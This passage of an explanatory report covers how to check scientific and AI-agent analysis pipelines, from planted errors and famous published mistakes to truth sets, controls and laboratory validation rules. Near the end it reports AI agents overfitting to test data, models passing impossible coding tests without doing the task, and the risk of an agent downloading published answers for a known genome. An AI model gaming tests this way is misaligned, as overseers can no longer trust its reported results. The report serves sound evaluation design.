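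### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A detection rate for planted errors is useful only if the same checks catch real errors about as often. DeMillo and colleagues argued that they should, because a test sensitive enough to catch every small change will usually catch larger mistakes too. In 2014, Just and colleagues examined this with 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, the test that exposed the fault also caught mutants (copies of the program with small planted changes) that the other tests had missed. Another 17% of the faults had no counterpart among the mutants. Papadakis and colleagues reported in 2018 that, among test sets of the same size, the share of mutants caught was only weakly related to the detection of real faults.

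Some of AI agents' errors look exactly like mutants. The code that dropped 184 eyes from Wu and colleagues' study used a strict inequality where it should have allowed equality, which is one of the standard changes in mutation analysis. But CMBAgent made an error in the choice of analysis when it fitted a Hubble constant that the data cannot determine. No small edit to a correct program would produce that error, so a high mutation score gives no assurance that the checks would catch errors of that kind.

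Copying defects from real work makes them more realistic but can introduce another bias. Zhou based 11 of the 15 wrong results with inadequate tests on problems that the pipeline's reviewer had found during earlier analyses. The reviewer would be expected to do well on these, because errors it had missed in those analyses could not be included in the test.

Models have done worse on errors that human reviewers had already missed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 errors from published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. In May 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Current models are far more capable, but a more recent test also went badly. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who asked several models to check four published theory papers that contained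 known errors. None located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers is a very small sample, and errors in mathematical arguments differ from those in CRED's policy studies. Still, errors that got past authors and referees are likely to be harder to find than the average error.

### A perfect score on 60 errors

Suppose a check catches all of 60 planted errors. If it really misses a share *p* of errors, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. This falls to 5% when

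*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> = 4.9%.

A check that misses almost one error in 20 could therefore still get a perfect score, though it would do so only one time in 20. For *n* errors the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is poor for small numbers, and the table uses the exact formula:

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could be as high as |
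|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

*VeriLoop* (2026) describes scripted checks that stopped five of seven defective research projects and a model reviewer that caught all seven. With only seven defective projects, the reviewer's true miss rate could still be as high as 35%. The experiment included 245 audits, but they covered the same 16 projects repeatedly, so they show how consistent the reviewer is rather than whether it would catch new errors. The second row of the table applies to Zhou's reviewer, which caught all 15 wrong results that tests had missed.

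All these limits assume that the planted errors are a random sample of the errors that agents make, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The uncertainty matters most when a check looks nearly perfect. Zhou's reviewer missed 1 of 47 defects, or 2%, but by the same reasoning its true miss rate could be almost 10%. Suppose it reviews 1,000 analyses, of which 300 are wrong, and rejects 58% of the correct ones. It then rejects about 406 correct analyses and approves the other 294. With a miss rate of 2%, it also approves about 6 wrong analyses, or 2% of all those it approves. With a miss rate of 10%, it approves about 30 wrong ones, or 9%.

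## Which published errors would these checks have caught?

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes scientists actually make, so it also helps to test the checks on published errors. A wrong number in a journal can go unnoticed for years because it causes no visible failure, unlike the Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error, which was discovered when the spacecraft was lost.

### Mirror-image proteins

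In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves fats across bacterial membranes. By 2005, it had published four more papers on MsbA and another transport protein, EmrE, and all five papers were wrong. The first mistake was in an in-house program that converted data from one format to another (Jeffrey, 2009, *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*).

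To find a protein's structure, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal and measure the strength of the reflections. Many reflections come in pairs, and heavy atoms in the crystal make the two members of a pair differ slightly. The sign of that difference helps distinguish the protein from its mirror image. Chang's program swapped the members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference without changing its size. This produced a mirror-image map of the protein, and the team fitted a model with normal geometry into it.

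Jeffrey tested how visible this mistake would be by flipping the signs in data from two proteins with known structures. The usual quality statistics were almost the same with and without the flip, so a tester who compared only those would have passed the faulty program. The flip turned the map into a mirror image, which was clear at a resolution of 1.8 ångströms, fine enough to show the shapes of individual amino acids. But it was very difficult to see which way the protein's spirals turned at 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of Chang's first structure.

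A rerun on a solved structure would have exposed the flip if the tester had used sharp data and compared the map with that structure. The solved structure would also have had to come from other software. Jeffrey found that a deliberately mirrored model could be used to solve a structure with essentially the same scores as the correct model.

Another plausible check, comparing part of MsbA with a similar protein whose structure was already known, would not have caught the error. In one of the MsbA structures, the wrong model matched the known protein slightly better than the corrected model did, with an average deviation of 1.3 ångströms over 195 atoms, compared with 1.5 over 176. Jeffrey notes that the model's builders knew about the resemblance, which may have influenced them.

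The one warning in the data was that the first model fitted poorly to measurements held back from the fitting. The team attributed this to disorder in the crystal and then fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which improved the score without correcting the structure.

Other scientists had doubts. *Retracted structures*, in The Scientist, quotes one who "knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why". In September 2006, more than five years after the first paper, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich provided the proof by publishing the structure of a related protein. Pincock's *Swiss Structures* credits that work with prompting the retraction of all five papers.

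### Genes under the wrong names

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that gene activity in cancer cells could predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the results from the public data. They could match the published patterns of activity, but the published gene names were one row off. The software read the measurements and the gene names from separate files, and the names file was not supposed to have a header line. Including one would give each gene its neighbour's name.

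Baggerly and Coombes first published their concerns in 2007 and gave a full account in 2009. They also found samples with the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" reversed. Meanwhile, Duke was using the predictions to choose treatments in clinical trials. Duke ended the trials in 2010, and the journal retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011.

Checking the program's predictions against known responses could have exposed the reversed labels but not the shifted gene names, because the program used only the numbers to make its predictions. To catch the shift, a tester could raise the recorded activity of one gene in all the sensitive samples and see whether the program reported that gene or its neighbour. The US Office of Research Integrity found in 2015 that Potti had also used false data, which neither test would have caught because both check the program rather than the data.

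Excel can also damage gene names by converting them to dates, turning SEPT2 into 2 September and MARCH1 into 1 March. Researchers described the problem as early as 2004. In 2016, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta scanned supplementary files in genetics journals and found such errors in about a fifth of the papers that had gene lists in Excel. A 2021 survey by Abeysooriya and colleagues, using better scanning software, found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 31%. By then, the committee that names human genes had renamed 27 genes, partly to avoid this problem.

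A small control file of randomly chosen genes would probably miss the error. If 27 of about 20,000 genes are vulnerable, a random list of 100 has an 87% chance of containing none of them. Deliberately including SEPT2 in the control file would work better, as would comparing every name in the final file with the names that went in.

### A script that depended on the computer

In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published scripts that help chemists identify molecules by predicting their chemical shifts, the positions of peaks in a magnetic resonance spectrum. A flexible molecule takes several shapes. The scripts read each shape's predicted shift from one set of files and its energy from another, then averaged the shifts, giving more weight to low-energy shapes.

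The scripts assumed that both sets of files would be listed in matching order, but the Python function that listed them does not guarantee any order. Suppose a molecule spends 90% of its time in a shape with a shift of 170 and 10% in one with a shift of 178. The correct average is 170.8, but the script calculates 177.2 if it mismatches the files.

The error stood for five years until Bhandari Neupane and colleagues at the University of Hawaii discovered it in 2019, when the same files gave correct results on Windows 10 and an older version of macOS but wrong results on a newer version of macOS and on Ubuntu Linux.

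A known-answer check on the original developers' computer would have passed, however often it was repeated, if that computer listed the files correctly. The same check on an affected computer would have exposed the fault, but only if it used a molecule with more than one shape. AI agents often write and test code in a temporary Linux environment, so a laboratory that later runs the code on its own machines should repeat the check there.

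### Microbes that were human

In 2020, Poore, Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 33 types of cancer each had a distinctive mix of microbes, which a program could use to tell the cancers apart. In 2023, Gihawi, Salzberg and colleagues reanalysed the raw data for three of the cancers and reported two major errors. First, the pipeline had counted many human DNA reads as bacterial, partly because some of the bacterial genomes in its database were contaminated with human DNA. Second, the step that adjusted the counts for differences between laboratories had added a pattern that marked each type of cancer, so some microbes with raw counts of zero in nearly every sample had adjusted values that differed between cancers. The original team disputed the criticism, but the journal retracted the paper in 2024.

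DNA from human cells grown in sterile conditions would have been a good negative control for the first error, since any large count of bacteria would be false. Simulated human reads might not have revealed the error. If a tester generates them from the same reference genome that the pipeline uses to filter out human DNA, the filter will remove nearly all of them, but the reads that cause false counts in real samples are the ones it misses.

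Shuffling the cancer labels before the adjustment would expose the second error if the adjustment used those labels directly. But if the pattern came from something linked to cancer type, such as the hospital that supplied the tumour, shuffling the labels would break that link and the faulty analysis would pass. The tester should instead shuffle the microbe counts among patients and leave each patient's other records intact. The counts then contain no information about cancer, so a program that still identifies the cancers must be using a pattern that the adjustment added.

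### Five missing countries

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians cited the paper to argue for cutting government spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the figure and asked for the spreadsheet. Its formula covered only 15 of the 20 rows, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

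In 2013, Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected average of +2.2%. The formula mistake caused only a small part of the difference. Of the five missing countries, only Belgium had a figure in the high-debt column, and restoring it raises the average from −0.1% to about 0.3%. The rest came mainly from missing years of data and from the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country equal weight, so one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. They admitted the spreadsheet mistake but defended the weighting.

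Changing one country's figure at a time would have revealed that the formula's range was too short, because the average would not have changed when Belgium's figure did. No reference dataset could show how much weight to give one year in New Zealand, since that depends on the question the average is meant to answer.

### The verdicts

| Error | Check | Caught or missed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
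| Mirrored proteins | Compare the map of a solved protein with its known structure | Caught, with sharp data | The map is a mirror image |
| Mirrored proteins | Compare quality statistics | Missed | They depend on the size of the differences, not the sign |
| Shifted gene names | Plant an effect in one gene | Caught | The program names the neighbouring gene |
| Shifted gene names | Predict known drug responses | Missed | Predictions do not use the names |
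| Gene names turned into dates | Compare names before and after | Caught | The altered names no longer match |
| Gene names turned into dates | Add ERCC spike-ins | Missed | Their names do not look like dates |
| File order | Known answer on the developers' computer | Missed | The files happen to be in the right order |
| File order | Known answer on an affected computer | Caught, if the molecule has several shapes | The average is wrong |
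| Human DNA counted as bacterial | Sequence sterile human cells | Caught | The sample should contain no bacteria |
| Cancer pattern added by the adjustment | Shuffle the counts before adjusting them | Caught | The program still identifies the cancers |
| Short spreadsheet formula | Change one country at a time | Caught | Five rows have no effect |
| Short spreadsheet formula | Give every country the same growth rate | Missed | The average of 15 equal numbers is the same as that of 20 |
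| Weighting of countries | Any reference dataset | Missed | The choice is a matter of judgement |

The right check is easy to choose once the error is known. Chang told Gawrylewski of The Scientist that the software's reading of the data had once seemed as trustworthy as a social security number. Someone that confident in a program is unlikely to test whether it swaps pairs of reflections. A fairer test of these checks would ask people to choose them before learning about the error.

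These cases also include only errors that somebody found. Suppose that 100 papers each contain one error, and that rerunning the analysis on a control would expose 50 of them. If other scientists eventually find 80% of those 50 but only 10% of the rest, 45 errors will be known, and the control would have caught 40 of them. It would seem to catch 89% of errors when it catches half. Eklund and colleagues found the false positives in brain imaging because they had hundreds of resting scans to test the methods on, and many fields have nothing similar.

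### AI as an error hunter

AI can now search thousands of published papers for errors. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to rerun the code behind published economics papers. The workflow flagged discrepancies in the article or appendix of 3,460 out of 4,452 papers (78%). A discrepancy does not always affect a paper's conclusion, and a paper can be wrong even when rerunning its code reveals no discrepancy. For example, rerunning Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would give the same wrong growth figure of −0.1%, though the workflow also varies the analysis, which might have raised suspicions.

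The results can be good when an expert reads every flag. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and all five mistakes were real, including one in a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. With only five flags, though, the true rate of false flags could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for planted errors.

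A much larger audit in November 2026 caused a dispute. Casey Handmer announced that the project had audited 50,000 astrophysics papers and, with help from Claude Opus 5.5, found 872 major errors, most of them still uncorrected. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of the papers received only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism or leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 claims came from a closer examination of 659 papers, about 1.3 per paper.

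Durrett, a computer scientist, says many of the supposed errors are the AI's own mistakes. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey reviewed a few claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper, which reported that a simulation of how galaxies build up heavy elements matched observations. Astronomers estimate the amounts of these elements from the light of glowing gas, using formulas called calibrations, which can give quite different answers. According to the audit, the simulation matched observations from different periods of cosmic history only because the paper mixed calibrations.

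Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. The audit's proposed correction was barely readable and relied too much on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey is an author of one of the studies that the audit listed as criticizing the paper, so he was not simply defending it.

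Other claims should be easier to settle. The fourth on the list is that a method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, although its paper says it does. A tester could simulate one explosion with the method and compare the total momentum before and after.

Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 claims and chose papers he already knew, so his review does not show how many of them are wrong. Experts could estimate the share that are wrong to within about 13 percentage points by judging a random sample of 60. The need for such samples is growing as audits become cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the price of the cheapest model that detects half the errors in their benchmark fell about 90-fold in a year.

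## Why do pipelines that pass still fail on real data?

Laboratories check a pipeline on a control and then use it on real data, so it can genuinely pass the check and still give wrong results. The control may be easier than the real data or differ from them in some other way that matters, or the developers may have adjusted the pipeline until it did well on that particular control.

### Genes that the truth set left out

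Genome in a Bottle's truth sets omit the parts of the genome that its methods could not resolve, and pipelines make many of their mistakes there. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* describes an update that expanded HG002's truth set from 85% to 92% of the genome, excluding the sex chromosomes. When one set of variants from short reads was checked against both versions, the new truth set revealed eight times as many missed variants as the old one.

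*Curated variation benchmarks for challenging medically-relevant autosomal genes* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 4,697 genes with a possible link to disease, 395 were at most 90% covered by the existing truth set. The team reconstructed both copies of HG002's chromosomes from long reads, which gave them a reliable new truth set for 273 of these genes. The variants in the new set were harder to find. DeepVariant, a widely used variant-calling program, found 99.5% of the insertions and deletions longer than 15 letters in the old truth set but 84.9% of those in the new one.

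Some of the worst errors came from the reference genome. The GRCh38 version contains a false second copy of CBS, a gene whose failure causes a disorder that can lead to blood clots and intellectual disability. Many reads from the real gene align to the false copy, so evidence for a variant is missing from the real gene's location, where a doctor would look. Two other medically relevant genes, CRYAA and KCNE1, have the same problem. A standard short-read pipeline found only 8% of the variants in the affected genes. When the team masked the false copies, the same pipeline found 100%. Nothing in the original output would have looked wrong, because a gene with no reported variants looks healthy.

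The reference also has the opposite fault, showing only one copy of a sequence that people carry in two places. Reads from both places align to the single copy, and the differences between them look like variants. Parts of one such gene, KMT2C, produced 277 of the 386 false variants DeepVariant reported in the new benchmark. *FixItFelix* provides a corrected GRCh38 that repairs both faults, which affect 33 protein-coding genes.

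An overall score can hide these errors, just as it can hide a skipped chromosome. The new benchmark has just over 20,000 small variants, while the older truth sets average about 3.7 million per person, according to *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant*. The difficult genes therefore need to be scored separately.

### Simulators that share the analysis's assumptions

Some analyses infer causes from measurements, such as the shape of an object from the sound waves it scatters. Testing such an analysis on data simulated with its own model is called an "inverse crime". Wirgin's *The inverse crime* traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that using the same model for both simulation and analysis makes the test trivial.

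The shared assumption often concerns noise. Suppose an agent averages *n* readings, each with a standard deviation of *σ*, and assumes that their errors are independent. It reports a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. But if all the readings come from one instrument with a small calibration error, their errors are correlated. Let every pair have the same correlation, *ρ*. The sum of the errors then has *n* variances of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*², so the variance of the average is

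(*σ*²/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The true standard error is therefore √[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] times the reported one. The table shows the effect when *ρ* is 0.1:

| Readings | True standard error ÷ reported one | Coverage of the "95%" interval, independent noise | Coverage, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 95% | 84% |
| 25 | 1.8 | 95% | 71% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 95% | 45% |
| 400 | 6.4 | 95% | 24% |

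If the simulator also draws independent errors, the tester sees the third column and passes the analysis. The real data would not reveal the problem either, because a calibration error shifts all the readings together, so their scatter around the average looks exactly like independent noise. To detect it, the tester has to put a shared error into the simulation or take some readings with a second instrument.

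*Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), on inferring asteroid shapes, warns that simulating data with the analysis's own model of the physics or the noise can produce "much too overconfident solutions". *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging with electric currents, recommends simulating the data with an independent model, or at least on a much finer grid that is not just a subdivision of the analysis's own. *AdjointFlow* (2026), an AI system for imaging with waves, was trained on data from one numerical scheme and also tested on data from less accurate schemes. This guards against dependence on numerical details, but all the schemes approximate the same physics, so the tests would not reveal an error in the physics.

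*The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 programs that simulate gene activity in single cells, each using a real dataset as its model. It also compared nine methods for sorting cells into types, using both real and simulated data. The methods consistently scored higher on the simulated data, probably because the simulated cell types were less complex and less noisy than real ones.

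The ranking of the nine methods also correlated only weakly between real and simulated data, so an agent that chose its method by testing all nine on simulated cells could easily choose a poor one. Picking the most realistic simulator doesn't reliably solve this. The simulator muscat was among the best at reproducing the general features of real data, but it gave some of the least faithful rankings. SPsimSeq, which was mediocre at reproducing those features, gave the most faithful ranking in a separate comparison of methods for combining data from different batches. Crowell and colleagues say it is still unclear which features a simulator must get right for a given task.

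### Controls that behave unlike patients' samples

A physical control avoids simulated noise, but it may react differently from a real sample. In laboratory medicine, a reference material is called commutable if it behaves like patients' samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that the same amount of a substance should produce the same response in the reference material as in routine samples. They stress that commutability always concerns a pair of measurement methods. A material can be commutable for methods A and B but not for A and C.

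Suppose two instruments both read 100 on a patient's sample that contains 100 units of an enzyme. The control serum also contains 100 units, but its manufacturer has processed it to keep longer, and the second instrument reads 90 on it. If a technician adjusts that instrument until it reads 100 on the control, it will pass its check but read too high for every patient, giving 111 for this one.

*External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* describes a Dutch organization that sent laboratories both commutable and ordinary control material for six enzymes. The standard deviation between laboratories was 2.2% to 4.9% of the average for the commutable material and 4.6% to 10.8% for the ordinary material. The ordinary material therefore made the laboratories appear to disagree about twice as much as they did.

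The same difficulty affects blood tests for tumour DNA. According to the review *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies*, no commercial reference material matches patients' DNA in every respect, and a poor choice can shift the estimated detection limit. One difference is the length of the DNA fragments, and an agent could write code that works only for the control's lengths. For example, if the control's fragments are all about 200 letters long, a filter that discards everything under 160 letters would keep every planted mutation, but it would lose most of the mutations in a patient whose tumour DNA came in fragments of 150.

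To test a material for commutability, a laboratory measures it and patients' samples with both methods, then checks whether the material's results fall among the patients' results. Few laboratories do this routinely. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* describes how hard it is to get enough material from patients, and *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* notes that experts have not agreed on how close a match must be.

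### Tuning to the test

Even a realistic control becomes less informative if developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose a truth set has 1,000 items and an agent tries 100 versions of a pipeline, each of which is really 90% accurate. The standard deviation of each score due to chance is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 100 will score about 92.4% on the truth set but only about 90% on new items. Versions of one pipeline usually share many errors, so the inflation is normally smaller.

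With millions of variants in a truth set, luck of this kind hardly matters. The greater danger is that the settings come to suit one person's DNA or one sequencing machine. Testing on a chromosome kept out of the tuning reveals settings that suit only particular sequences, but that chromosome still comes from the same person and machine. A new person sequenced in another laboratory is a better test. *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant* trained its program on six people and held back a seventh, HG003. He is the father of HG002, one of the six, so his DNA was not entirely new to the program.

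*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found that AI agents do not always overfit when they reuse a test set. Agents developed models for eight datasets, and other agents then tried to reproduce the results from a summary of at most 32 tokens, without seeing the test set. They largely succeeded, which suggests that the gains came from choices that are good in general. But when agents could read the test data and were told to maximize the score at all costs, their test score was more than 10% better than their score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

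Bertran and colleagues also tried telling agents only whether each new version beat the previous best. This restriction limits how much the agents can learn about the test set, and they did at least as well as with full scores. With 5,000 test items, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the final measured accuracy should be within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence.

Other recent results show what can happen without such limits:

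- Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three models repeatedly rewrite scientific and cryptographic programs to run faster. Of 53 improvements on the test settings, 16 did not carry over to new settings, and two of those gave wrong results there. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test.
- *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports on contest programs that two AI systems had improved on public tests. On the private tests for one problem, one program gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.
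- *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more machine-learning contests if they had chosen their final entries by the hidden test score. Part of that gain would itself be luck, since choosing by the test score favours entries that happen to suit the test.

Performance can drop on new data for reasons other than tuning. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou et al., 2026) asked agents to build models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one task, the training and test patients came from the same two hospitals. In the other, the agents had data from only one of those hospitals, and their models were tested on patients from the second. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that never raises an alarm scores 0.

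| Model builder | Same hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.446 | 0.231 |
| Autoresearch (Codex with instructions to test one change at a time) | 0.440 | 0.268 |
| Simple baseline with fixed settings | 0.381 | 0.199 |

The baseline had almost no tuning, yet its score fell by about the same proportion as Codex's, so the change of hospital is a more likely cause than the agents' search. Some of the drop may also be because the second hospital's patients are harder to predict. Giving Codex 500 labelled patients from the new hospital raised its score only to 0.299. But on a different task, predicting deaths in intensive care, the training data covered many hospitals and Codex's AUC barely changed, from 0.877 to 0.875. A model trained at a single hospital should therefore be tested at another one before anyone relies on it there.

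### Better references

A check that is too easy can still be useful when a pipeline fails it. A pipeline that misses many variants in the easy parts of the genome has a problem, however it performs on the difficult genes. Wirgin defends the inverse crime for a similar reason. In one example, an analysis tries to locate a mirror from the wave it reflects at a single frequency. Even with perfect data from its own model, the analysis finds infinitely many possible positions, spaced half a wavelength apart. The researcher learns, before spending money on an experiment, that the measurement needs another frequency. Non-commutable controls are an exception, because a sound method can fail on them.

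Each remedy deals with a different weakness:

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add difficult regions and score them separately | The reference covers the easy part | Developers tune to the new regions |
| Simulate with an independent model and correlated noise | The simulator shares the analysis's assumptions | Both models share a mistaken idea |
| Choose controls that behave like patients' samples | The control reacts differently | A new method reacts differently again |
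| Hold back people or hospitals, and limit feedback | The pipeline suits the reference | The held-back data omit the same difficult cases |

Widening a reference also introduces mistakes, because the added answers are the hardest to establish. When Wagner and colleagues compared their draft benchmark with seven sets of variants, they found errors in 215 small regions of the benchmark. For two of the seven sets, most of the insertion and deletion disagreements they examined came from errors in the benchmark. They removed the errors they found and excluded 122 of the 395 difficult genes.

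The newer, complete genome of HG002 fills many of the remaining gaps, but *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant* has already used it as training data to get beyond the easy regions. A high score on HG002 therefore no longer shows how well that program would do on a genome it wasn't trained on.

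## What can AI pipelines borrow from regulated laboratories?

Laboratories that test patients' blood or measure drugs for a regulator must run controls. Written rules specify how many, how close the results must be to the expected values, and what to do after a failure. Before using a method, a laboratory must also show that the method works (method validation). In proficiency testing, an outside organization later sends many laboratories the same unknown samples and grades their answers.

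### Validation before use

Drug regulators agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures* presents the guideline for testing medicines themselves. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), known as M10, covers the measurement of drugs in blood and other biological samples. Validation establishes several properties of a method:

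- accuracy, or how close its average reading is to the true value
- precision, or how little repeated readings scatter
- range, the concentrations over which it works
- detection limit, the smallest amount it can distinguish from nothing

For the most common type of method, M10 requires the laboratory to add known amounts of the drug to drug-free samples at four or more concentrations and measure each concentration at least five times per run, in at least three runs. The average must be within 15% of the true value, and the standard deviation no more than 15% of the average. Both limits are 20% at the lowest concentration.

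Suppose five readings of a 100-unit sample are 104, 98, 110, 95 and 103. Their average is 102 and their standard deviation is 5.8, so the method passes. Readings of 82, 83, 83, 83 and 84 are far more precise but fail because their average is 17% too low. Repeated runs of an AI agent measure only precision, so they would not reveal this kind of error.

### Controls in every batch

A laboratory must still run controls after validation. M10 requires every run to include at least two controls at each of three levels (low, medium and high), and the total must be at least 5% of the number of study samples. The laboratory spreads the controls among the study samples and processes everything together.

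The run passes if at least two-thirds of the controls, and at least half at each concentration, are within 15% of their true values. With six controls, two may fail, but not both at the same concentration. If the run fails, the laboratory rejects all results from that run.

This rule catches large errors but lets small ones through. If random error has a standard deviation of 5% of the true value, a method that reads 10% too high on average will pass about 91% of runs with six controls, while one that reads 20% too high will pass fewer than 1%.

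### Measuring real samples again

Spiked controls can pass even when repeat measurements of patients' samples disagree. Repeating measurements on samples from people or animals that have taken the drug, known as "incurred" samples, is called incurred sample reanalysis. Canadian regulators asked for some repeat measurements in the early 1990s. Officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised the problem again at a workshop in 2006, and participants at a 2008 workshop worked out most of the present rule.

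Such a sample contains things that a spiked control lacks, including substances the body makes from the drug. Suppose a patient's sample contains 100 units of a drug and enough of a breakdown product to form another 60 units if it all turned back into the drug. If 5% has turned back by the first measurement and 50% by the second, the readings are 103 and 130. The spiked control contains no breakdown product, so it reads 100 both times. (Poor commutability can add to the difference.)

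ICH divides the difference between the two readings by their average, which here gives 27/116.5, or 23%. At least two-thirds of the repeats must agree within 20%, or within 30% for methods that rely on antibodies or similar binding molecules. The laboratory repeats 10% of the first 1,000 samples and 5% of the rest, on a different day from the original measurement. A study with 1,600 samples therefore needs 130 repeats, of which 87 must agree. If too few agree, the laboratory has to look for the cause.

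A laboratory could do the same with an AI agent by having it reanalyse a random selection of the real datasets from scratch. This would reveal results that change when the agent makes different choices, but not mistakes that it makes every time.

### Open and blind proficiency tests

The international standard ISO 13528 describes how to grade a proficiency test with a z-score,

*z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*,

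where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the standard deviation that the organizers use for grading. If a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, *σ* is 0.5 and a laboratory reports 11.2, its z-score is 2.4. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable, and anything in between is a warning.

Under the US rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year for most regulated tests and has to get at least four right. Blood typing requires all five. One pass is weak evidence of accuracy, because a laboratory that gets 10% of samples wrong will still meet the four-out-of-five standard about 92% of the time if its errors are independent.

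Laboratories usually know which samples are tests. In 1977, LaMotte and colleagues compared openly mailed test samples with samples disguised as patients' and found that laboratories did worse on the disguised ones. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported on disguised urine samples sent to 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. Error rates ranged across laboratories from 19% to 100% for samples containing amphetamines and from 11% to 94% for those containing barbiturates. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories seemed to take more care with samples they knew to be tests.

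Staff have good reason to give proficiency-test samples special treatment, because a laboratory that repeatedly fails proficiency testing for an analysis can lose permission to perform it. They might recalibrate the instrument first, give the sample to the best analyst, or measure it several times and report the average. CLIA forbids such special treatment. It also forbids sending a proficiency-test sample to another laboratory, even if staff would normally send a patient's sample there for confirmation, because the grade would then reflect the other laboratory's work. A laboratory that deliberately sends out a proficiency-test sample can lose its certificate.

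Blind tests avoid the problem but are harder to arrange. In a 2014 US government survey, only about 10% of public crime laboratories used them, so few forensic error rates from blind tests are available to compare with those from open tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that blind tests are feasible. By the end of 2018, it had put 973 test samples into its ordinary casework. Analysts had completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests.

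Language models, too, sometimes pass a test without doing the task. ImpossibleBench showed this with coding problems that no honest solution could pass. An agent that recognizes a famous reference genome and downloads the published answers is like a laboratory that sends its test sample to another laboratory. A control for an agent should therefore match the real data in file name style, format and size, and the agent should be unable to look up the answer. LIGO's blind injection in 2010 similarly hid a test from human analysts.

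### A method that changes between runs

A laboratory can rely on its validation because its staff follow the same written procedure every day. An agent may write new code for every dataset, and the quality can vary as widely as it did between sessions in HEP-Ex-Bench. Validating one session's script therefore doesn't show that the next session's script works.

A laboratory that freezes a script after testing it can validate the script much like a chemical method. A few controls are still worth running because they take little effort and because file formats and other software can change, even though the script itself does not wear out like an instrument. If the agent writes new code each time, controls are essential. They need to go through the same code as the real data, in the same run, and a failed control should invalidate the whole run.

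The underlying model can change too. When a laboratory replaces a detector or changes how it prepares samples, M10 calls for partial validation, ranging from one accuracy and precision test to nearly the full set. A new model version is at least as big a change as a new detector because it may alter any step of the analysis, and new instructions or tools can also affect many steps. Providers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the laboratory should record the exact version whenever they disclose it. Controls in every run may also reveal an unannounced update.

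If the change happens mid-study, the old and new results may not be comparable. When a study combines two methods, M10 requires the laboratory to measure the same controls at least three times with each method, and to measure at least 30 real samples with both if they are available. A team that switches models mid-study could likewise have both models analyse the same 30 real datasets.

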